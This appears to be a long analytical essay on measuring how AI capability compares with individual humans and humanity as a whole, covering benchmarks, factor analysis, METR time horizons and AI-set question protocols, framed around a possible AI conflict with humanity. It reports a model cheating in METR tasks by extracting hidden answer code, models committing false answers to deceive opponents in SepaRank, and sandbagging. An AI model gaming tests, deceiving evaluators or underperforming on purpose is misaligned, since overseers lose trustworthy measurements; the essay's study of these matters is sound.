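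The 60% and the 100% can both come from people of identical ability. If ten people attempt a task and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 99.8% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and Chollet and colleagues wanted only tasks that people could solve, so the 100% partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

The panel's 100% also assumes that the group always knows which of its members is right. That may be reasonable for a puzzle with a checkable answer, but it failed in Kasparov's game against the World. On move 54, the advisers' recommendations included the moves that would have drawn, and the voters chose a different one. The World would have passed that test if it had scored a point whenever any adviser found a good enough move. Groups in a war or a negotiation often have a member who sees the right answer but learn who it was only afterwards.

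Counting AI models as a team has the same effect. If one model solves 80% of the puzzles and a second solves half of the rest, together they solve 90%.

### Hacking and persuasion

In hacking competitions, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems and score a point for each hidden piece of text they recover. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov invited developers to enter AI agents in two such competitions alongside human teams. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of one and the top 10% of the other. From the human results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that the agents could reliably solve problems that took the median human participant an hour or less.

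A percentile of this kind depends heavily on who signs up. A team that comes 20th is in the top 5% of 400 registered teams, but only in the top 10% if half of those teams solved nothing and are left out. Anthropic also entered its model Claude in several human competitions in 2025. Claude often finished in the top quarter but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest problems. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, so these results are more useful for deciding which human teams to count than for measuring the present gap.

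Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report a larger lead in persuasion, a less technical skill. AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This ratio is meaningful because money, unlike chess ratings, has a true zero.

Canvassers approach different people, so a charity could make up for a threefold disadvantage by hiring three times as many. But an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, so its lead in total donations would be much more than three to one. Debate is harder to scale, since ten champions talking to one listener may be no more convincing than one. The experiments also compare AI with individual professionals, whereas political parties and churches persuade people over years, through friends and neighbours they already trust. An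 AI that people knew to be hostile would have to overcome more suspicion than one raising money for charity.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

If groups have a general ability, as individuals seem to, a single score per group might replace these separate contests. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested for such an ability in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which they named *c*, accounted for about 43% of the variation between groups.

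They then tested whether *c* predicted performance on a new task. In the first study, 40 groups of three played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* had a correlation of 0.52 with its result, accounting for about 27% of the variance in the results, while its members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.19, accounting for about 4%. Groups with a higher *c* took turns more evenly in conversation, and their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

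Later researchers disputed nearly every part of this. Barlow and Dennis (2016) found no general factor in groups that communicated by text. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak, and that the pattern could arise if some groups made little effort on every task. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that the members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They did not find that turn-taking or the number of women mattered.

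Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) replied with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They found support for the factor, and also found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill. Woolley's side has more data, but some of it comes from laboratories and methods that the critics question.

The two sides of this dispute imply different ways to measure humanity's ability. If Bates and Gupta are right, we can estimate a small group's ability from its members' test scores. If Woolley is right, we have to test the group itself, and humanity could become much more capable by cooperating better, without anyone becoming cleverer. Neither answer would put a group and an AI on one scale, because *c* describes how small groups differ from one another. We can't infer from it how far a group of five is above one person, or how *c* would change if the group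 had five million members.

### A civilisation with years to respond

Nobody has tested a group that resembles humanity in a conflict. The groups that worked together most closely had two to five members and worked for a few hours. The largest group had 143,000 members, but most of them only voted occasionally. The longest contest took four months. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, which is far outside what has been tested.

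People change their methods when they lose, so time would matter. A government that failed to stop an attack could replace its commanders, train specialists, build new equipment and ban the systems it had relied on. A chess crowd can only become better organised, as Carlsen's opponents did. Institutions also preserve what people learn after those people leave. But institutions can hold a group back when officials hide failures or protect their budgets, and none of these experiments can show which effect would be larger. The AI side was just as limited, since no contest pitted people against millions of copies of a system that could work together for years.

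In most of the contests, the opponent also couldn't interfere. A forecasting bot doesn't try to deceive the superforecasters, and nobody sabotages people solving grid puzzles. Kasparov's game against the World was closer to a conflict, because the World planned its moves on a public bulletin board, and Kasparov revealed afterwards that he had read it throughout the game. Later teams moved their discussions to password-protected forums, but it would be harder for several billion people to plan in private.

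## What test scores say about how many dimensions capability has

Woolley and her colleagues found their factor *c* using a technique psychologists developed to study individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists express this tendency as a single number, the general factor. AI researchers now apply the same technique to models, and some have found a similar number. If one such number covered both people and AIs, we could measure the capability gap on a single scale without deciding how to weigh software skills against persuasion.

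### How many scores become one

Suppose a hundred models each take forty tests. If scores on different tests were unrelated, describing a model would take forty numbers, but if the models came in the same order on every test, one number would be almost enough.

Principal component analysis, a simple relative of factor analysis, measures where real scores lie between these extremes. It searches for the weighted sum of the forty scores that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first component. It then searches for the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If every pair of the *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, then

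first component's share of the variance = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With forty tests, the first principal component accounts for 2.5% of the variance if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0, 51% if the correlation is 0.5, and 90% if it is 0.9. With only two tests, a correlation of 0.5 already gives 75%, so the percentage means little unless we know how many tests there were. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates out the variation specific to each test, such as luck or a skill that no other test needs, and explains only the variation the tests share. Neither principal component analysis nor factor analysis shows what causes the correlations.

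Item response theory, which exam designers use, starts from single questions. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. If *a* is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, someone one unit better succeeds 73% of the time and someone two units better 88%. This is the shape of Elo's curve, with the question as the opponent.

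The method works well even when some scores are missing. If one student takes exam papers 1 and 2 and another takes papers 2 and 3, their scores on paper 2 make them comparable, much as a shared opponent makes two chess players comparable.

### One strong component among AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in this way from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that took several of them. For each benchmark, it fits a logistic curve that converts a model's ECI into an expected score. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

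Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the highest at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have since taken the top two places.

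Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component accounted for about half the variance. By the formula above, forty tests would produce that share if a typical pair had a correlation of about 0.5. The component's twelve largest weights, which made up 80% of the total, were all positive and fairly similar. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch filled in missing scores with values from the five most similar models, which may make the models look more regular than they are.

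Epoch AI compared benchmarks directly and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. These are high correlations for tests meant to measure different things, but some of the correlation comes from models improving over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span many years correlate more strongly. Similarly, taller children between four and twelve know more words because they are older, but the link nearly disappears among eight-year-olds.

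Other factor analyses of language models have found different numbers of dimensions. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić (2023) found only one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that the rankings contain substantial measurement noise, so it is often unclear whether one model is better than another.

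Epoch's second component was much smaller than the first, and only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Claude models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

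The analyst compares two explanations of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world, though such training might still generalise well.

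This matters for arguments about catastrophe because no benchmark measures how well an AI would fight humanity. A high ECI would be good evidence of that ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would be little evidence of abilities that nobody had trained or tested.

### What an index point is worth

Even among AIs, the size of a gap in ECI depends on a convention, because the modelling assumptions determine the intervals. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

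Epoch's index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 166, so the first step was 20 points and the second was 16. If we replaced every score *x* with 10^(*x*/100) and redrew each benchmark's curve to match, the index would predict exactly the same benchmark scores. But the three models would then score 20.0, 31.6 and 45.7, making the first step 11.7 points and the second 14.1. Each step took about thirteen months, so whether progress slowed slightly or sped up depends on the scale.

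A chess rating has a firmer meaning because every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The essay notes that this meaning applies only to beating opponents. It also argues that benchmarks depend partly on the models, so an apparent acceleration in 2024 could be an artefact of how people measured progress. People tend to write new tests where current models fail.

### Why AIs and people need not lie on one line

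A factor describes how the members of one group differ from each other. Suppose three AIs and three people take a knowledge test and a puzzle test.

| Test-taker | Knowledge | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 50 | 20 |
| AI 2 | 70 | 40 |
| AI 3 | 90 | 60 |
| Person 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 100 |

Among the AIs, the two scores are perfectly correlated, so one component accounts for all the variance. The same is true among the people. But across all six test-takers the correlation is −0.33, and the first component is roughly knowledge minus puzzles. That component mostly shows whether a test-taker is an AI, and a higher value doesn't mean more ability. AI 3 leads Person 2 by 60 points in knowledge and trails by 20 in puzzles, so we still need to weight the two tests to decide who is ahead overall.

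AI models resemble one another, as we would expect, because developers train similar neural networks on overlapping text, borrow each other's methods and aim at the same benchmarks. A bigger training run also tends to improve many scores at once. People differ for other reasons, such as schooling, health and genes, and we have no reason to expect these to produce the same profile of strengths.

A factor also leaves out abilities that everyone in the tested group shares. Nearly all adults can recognise a friend's face, so that ability hardly affects comparisons between people, though it would matter a great deal in comparing them with a machine that lacked it.

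Real scores have crossed like the ones in the table. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond and the best models score 85–88%. The general public would surely do worse than the experts. Yet members of the public averaged about 60% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). Under item response theory with a single ability, whoever has more of that ability should score higher on every test, so one ability score for each test-taker can't fit both results. The competition entries were not the systems that took GPQA, and AI has improved at such puzzles since, so this crossing may have disappeared. It still shows that a strong factor among AIs' scores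 didn't place people and AIs on a single scale.

### Levels tied to the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to make comparisons with people meaningful without a general factor. They rate questions on 18 dimensions, including attention, logical reasoning, social cognition and five kinds of knowledge. They want a level to show how rare a person would be who could answer questions that hard. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed,

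level = −log_B(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5.

To estimate the base, they first have a language model use written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every dimension. They also use human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and a study of British adults aged 40 to 69.

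None of these sources sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate what share of humanity would answer each question correctly. They give the model the question, a description of the people who took it, and their success rate. In one PISA question, for example, students had to find a man's walking speed, and 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. The model has to adjust for factors such as access to education, what adults forget after school, and cognitive decline in old age.

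Each question gets a rarity level from the estimated share of people who succeed on it, and this level is compared with the question's rubric level. For each dimension, a straight line is fitted to the average rarity level at each rubric level, using only the questions where that dimension is the most demanding. A slope of 1 means that each step up the rubric divides the number of people who succeed by ten. This factor is the base, and a slope of *m* gives a base of 10^*m*.

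The bases differed widely. They were about 32 for volume (how long a competent person needs for the task), 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. If every base were 10, an AI at level 3 in both volume and knowledge would match one person in 1,000 on each. With the new bases, it would match one person in about 33,000 on volume but one in about 130 on knowledge. A base of 1 means that questions at the top of the rubric are no harder for people than those at the bottom, so comprehension levels don't measure how rare an ability is. On social cognition the line sloped downwards, probably because there were too few hard questions.

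Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in its other abilities relative to people. This fits the pattern on GPQA, and a single index can't show it.

To test their estimates, the five language models were given the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or people from one country, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, their estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's rate was off by about 7. On TIMSS, which is more varied, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They also had a weaker correlation with the true rates (0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83).

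Even the good result covers only people who took the tests. The subgroup is also part of the group whose rate the model predicts, which makes the task easier. The estimates for the whole world include infants and people who never went to school, and nobody has results to check those estimates against. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance.

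The top levels are the least certain. ICAR's largest sample has about 145,000 people, and only one or two of them would be expected to solve a level 5 question on a base-10 scale. That scale also ends at level 9.9, which corresponds to one person in eight billion, so the definition gives no level to a problem that no living person can solve.

### Rating the questions as well as the models

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures an AI's distance from mastering a task. It treats each question as an opponent. A model that answers correctly wins the match, so its rating rises and the question's rating falls. After every model has answered every question, Elo's formula predicts how each model will do on each question.

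The gap to mastery is the number of rating points a model would need to gain to reach a chosen expected score on the hardest question. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, the hardest question was rated 2446 and the best model 2159, so the model had a 16% chance of answering it correctly and was 287 points short of an even chance. Across six datasets covering vision, language and driving, the best AIs were between 233 and 387 points short at the 50% level and between 1,031 and 1,185 short at the 99% level. The second range adds no information about the models, because going from 50% to 99% always takes 798 points.

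One dataset, on planning a car's movements, included a human expert. The human was 21 points short of the level needed for an expected score of 50% on the hardest situation, and the best AI was 233 points short. The human's 212-point lead means the human's odds of success in any given situation were 3.4 times the AI's. A 50% score is a low standard for driving, though Sun and colleagues describe the human as close to the ideal at that level. By the same formula, the human was 819 points short of the level needed for 99%.

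This is a rare case in which a person and several AIs were rated on the same tests, although it covers only one person and one skill. The ratings depend on the assumption that results between models and questions are transitive. Sun and colleagues support this assumption by comparing predicted scores with actual ones, which differed by 2 to 7 percentage points on average. But they were predicting the same results used to calculate the ratings, which is easier than predicting new ones.

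The hardest question also has the least reliable rating. If every model fails a question, the formula puts no upper limit on its difficulty, just as it puts no upper limit on the rating of a chess player who wins every game. The question's final rating then depends partly on its starting value and on how many models tried it.

### Uneven profiles

Scores for separate subjects show differences between models that an overall index hides. According to Jaeho Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a lower overall index, 164 against Astra's 166, but scored higher in software engineering, at 167. These gaps between the models are small. At a rate of 14 points a year, three points is less than three months of progress, and Epoch's 90% interval for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159 to 166. When two models are this close,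 which one is better depends more on the kind of work than on the index.

A wide gap between two AIs' scores is much more informative. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. From those scores alone, one could rightly expect the newer model to do better on almost any benchmark. A single number is therefore a fair way to compare distant generations of models, as long as the tests resemble those in the index.

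A high ECI score doesn't show that an AI can replace a person at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index has no score that marks the level of a competent employee, so nobody could have inferred this result from it.

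Other comparisons of AI with people also produce profiles of strengths and weaknesses. Aguilera Briones describes a set of psychological tests by 33 researchers, on which AI was strong in knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. The newsletter article *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In one trial, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard without public instructions and wrote six games for it on the first attempt. But the article also finds that AI is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is one experienced user's judgement, and it excludes physical work and dealing with other people.

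A single number can't fairly summarize how an AI compares with people while their ability profiles differ so much. An AI could still be clearly ahead of humanity by leading on every dimension that matters. In a conflict that lasted for years, long-term memory would probably be one of those dimensions, since each side would have to remember what had already failed.

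## Measuring ability above the human range

If an AI led humanity on every dimension that matters, its test scores would show this only if the tests were hard enough. People wrote nearly all the tests described so far, and such tests become less useful as AI systems approach the limits of the test writers' abilities.

### Why tests stop working near the top

A test that everyone passes can't separate the people who take it. The logistic curve of item response theory shows how quickly a test loses this power as its questions get easier. Suppose every question distinguishes strong from weak test-takers equally well (*a* = 1), and model A's ability is one unit above model B's. On a hundred questions whose difficulty equals B's ability, B should get 50 right and A 73. On a hundred questions that are five units easier, B should get 99.3 right and A 99.8. The same one-unit lead now adds less than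 half a correct answer, and B has about an even chance of a perfect score.

Mistakes in the tests make the strongest models harder to compare, because when a model rarely fails, many of the points it does lose are due to wrong answer keys and faulty checkers. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports that neighbouring agents on several leaderboards are statistically tied, and that an earlier audit found flawed checks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents.

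When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated a little over a year after its release. A much better mathematician than Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher.

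Examiners can write harder questions only up to a point. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the hardest questions come from a small number of elite experts, whose work is expensive and difficult to scale. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* that once models surpass the experts, examiners no longer know which questions are both hard and checkable.

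People can check answers to some problems they can't solve. Anyone with a computer can check a claimed factorisation of a huge number, and a program can check a formal proof of a theorem that no person has proved. But problems that no person has solved have no human baseline. If an AI proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, it would be ahead of them on that problem, but nobody could tell whether they had been two years or two hundred years from a proof.

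### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, rather than using percentage scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. If an AI succeeded on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour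 tasks, its horizon would be two hours, because the curve uses the logarithm of time and two is halfway between one and four on a logarithmic scale.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an AI has an even chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

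To place a model on this scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, solved some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

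Near the ceiling, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The effect was far larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways.

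| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied mainly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

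METR is right to count cheating as failure when comparing programming skill. In a conflict, though, no examiner could disallow a strategy, and an AI would be dangerous partly because it could find unexpected ways to win. Counting every exploit as a success would probably overstate this ability, because flaws in a test environment may be much easier to find than flaws in a defended system.

### What an hour is worth

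Even well below the ceiling, the human baseline is less reliable than a figure in hours suggests. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR reports that most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also had little background on each task, as a new employee or freelancer would, so an expert who already knew the project would probably be faster.

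*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the measured times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or 28 hours. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any of the recalculations. METR's data therefore measure AI's rate of improvement much more reliably than its current level of ability.

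Human time also isn't an even scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

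Time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Tasks inside companies are also harder than those in METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research at no more than a few hours. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI estimates the lengths of its tasks and METR times most of its own, but the difference is large enough to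 matter.

METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

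Open-ended tasks raise the highest level of ability a test can measure, but they rely on human judges, who have to be better than the models at recognising good work. Human completion times for the longest tasks are also estimates, because hardly anyone will spend months on a task to provide a baseline. A task that one person must do alone has no human completion time if it would take longer than a working lifetime of about 80,000 hours.

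Another version of the time horizon reaches its limit even earlier. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an AI's reliability with people's at each task length, since people also fail at long tasks, and finds that horizons measured this way have risen much more steeply than METR's. But any AI at least as reliable as people at every length would have an infinite horizon, so the measure couldn't distinguish an AI slightly better than people from one vastly better.

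### One model, two scores

An AI's test score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules by acting, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, with different software around the model.

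The difference came from the harness, the program that passes the puzzle to the model and controls how much of its earlier play the model sees. The lower score was obtained with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all models alike. The higher one was obtained with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage a model's context, the text it can take into account at one time.

The foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which makes sense for a ranking. The 99.9% is more relevant to estimating the gap between an AI and humanity, because an AI in a conflict would use whatever software helped it, just as people would use their own tools. That estimate also depends on how much of the improvement would carry over to tasks the harness's designers had not seen. Because 99.9% is close to the maximum, the test can't show how much better than people such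 a system might be.

### Gaps measured in human ranges

Another approach is to compare an AI's lead over the best humans with the differences between people. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

We can test the definition on chess, which has a good rating scale. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2500, the best human ever, at 2882, is 382 points ahead, and a superintelligent player needs a lead of twice that, 764 points. Stockfish's lead is just enough by one estimate, 818 points, but falls short by the other, 548 points. If the typical player is instead a club member rated 1600, the human range is 1,282 points and the AI needs a rating of 5446. Even perfect play might not earn that rating,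 since a good enough opponent might still draw some games. It is therefore uncertain whether Stockfish is superintelligent at chess.

Most abilities have no agreed scale, and the choice of scale can completely change what a given gap means. Suppose a typical adult runs 100 metres in 15 seconds, against the world record of 9.58. Measured in seconds, the record-holder leads by 5.42, so a superhuman runner with twice that lead over him would need a time of −1.26 seconds, which is impossible. Measured by speed, the record-holder leads by 3.8 metres per second, so the superhuman runner would need to run at 18 metres per second and finish in 5.6 seconds. Neither measure is wrong, but only speed gives a possible time. We can at least see the problem for running, but nobody knows which scale to use for strategy or scientific insight.

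Yudkowsky has long argued that people overestimate the width of the human range. On his scale of intelligence, a mouse and a chimpanzee are far to the left, while the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, because all humans share nearly the same brain. On this view, an AI that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's, and nothing would make it stop there.

Critics reply that at mathematics, chess or programming, a typical person is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. This is partly due to practice, which the picture isn't about, and partly because a narrow range in each of several abilities can produce a wide range in performance on a job that combines them. The psychologist David Wechsler argued in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) that for abilities with a true zero, the best person in a thousand is usually only two or three times as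 good as the worst. If a job's output is the product of four unrelated abilities, and the best person is 2.5 times as good as the worst at each, then someone who is best at all four is about 39 times as productive as someone who is worst at all four.

The history of AI does not give a single width for the human range of ability. A chess program first played in human tournaments in 1967, at the level of an ordinary amateur, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. The time AI takes to cross the range is a poor measure of its width, because it also depends on how much effort and computing power developers put in.

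*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale. It argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that excellent results on one kind of test don't show broad ability.

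IQ is the most familiar unit based on the human range. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposed we had established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, and remarked that we would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it could be a collection of special-purpose algorithms for solving IQ questions.

An IQ of 6,455 also has no meaning. IQ scores express how rare a result is, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and about one person in eight billion would score 195 or more. A score of 6,455 would be 424 standard deviations above the average, and no human population could be large enough to contain such a person. *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence* (Romero, 2026) proposes population-based levels, but they have the same limit.

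### Letting the AIs set the questions

Han and colleagues, of the Princeton Superalignment group, remove the human examiners. In their protocol, SepaRank, AI models write questions for one another, and a question is good if it divides the models that try to answer it.

1. One model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and commits to one of them.
2. Five other models, the solvers, each report the probability that the committed answer is 1.
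3. The proposer earns four times the variance of those probabilities, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.
4. Each solver receives a Brier score against the committed answer, where lower is better.
5. After every model has had a turn as proposer, the protocol compares each model's results as proposer and as solver with the average of the field, and adds the two together with equal weight.

If three solvers answer 90% and two answer 10%, the variance is 0.154 and the proposer scores 0.61. If all five answer 95%, it scores zero, because the question was too easy to separate them. It also scores zero if they all answer 50%, so it gains nothing by asking something only it can know. Sensible solvers will all answer 50% if the proposer asks which number it is thinking of, or if it multiplies two large primes and asks about the factors, which they can't work out.

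Every few rounds, the protocol makes the strongest models more likely to be solvers. Otherwise, a proposer could keep earning points with questions that separate strong models from weak ones but don't show how the strongest models rank against each other.

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds, using two kinds of question. The proposer either wrote a short computer program and committed to what it would return, or wrote a question in ordinary English. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places with both kinds, and GPT-4o-mini came last. The two rankings correlated at 0.93. On the English questions, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 was too small to distinguish from chance.

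The rankings also agreed with ordinary benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 with an average of the benchmarks, 0.91 with GPQA Diamond and lowest, at 0.61, with GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. That is encouraging for a method that uses no human questions or judges. But the study tested only eleven models, and they ranged from an old, small one to some of the best of 2026, so almost any reasonable test would rank the weakest and strongest correctly. To save money, Han and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning, which they suspect is why two Chinese models did badly.

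A proposer could commit to a false answer. In the programming games, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as much. A false commitment can split the solvers between those who work out the program's true result and those who suspect the proposer of lying. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest. Claude Opus 4.8 was third best at answering but finished fifth in these games because its own questions were too easy. It committed honestly 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, which often explained the calculation to its opponents.

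This makes the ranking harder to interpret. Deceiving opponents and predicting their lies would be valuable in a conflict, so a test can reasonably reward those skills, but Opus 4.8's result may reflect its habits more than its ability. Any test can underestimate a system's ability if the system does not try its best, whether from habit or deliberate sandbagging.

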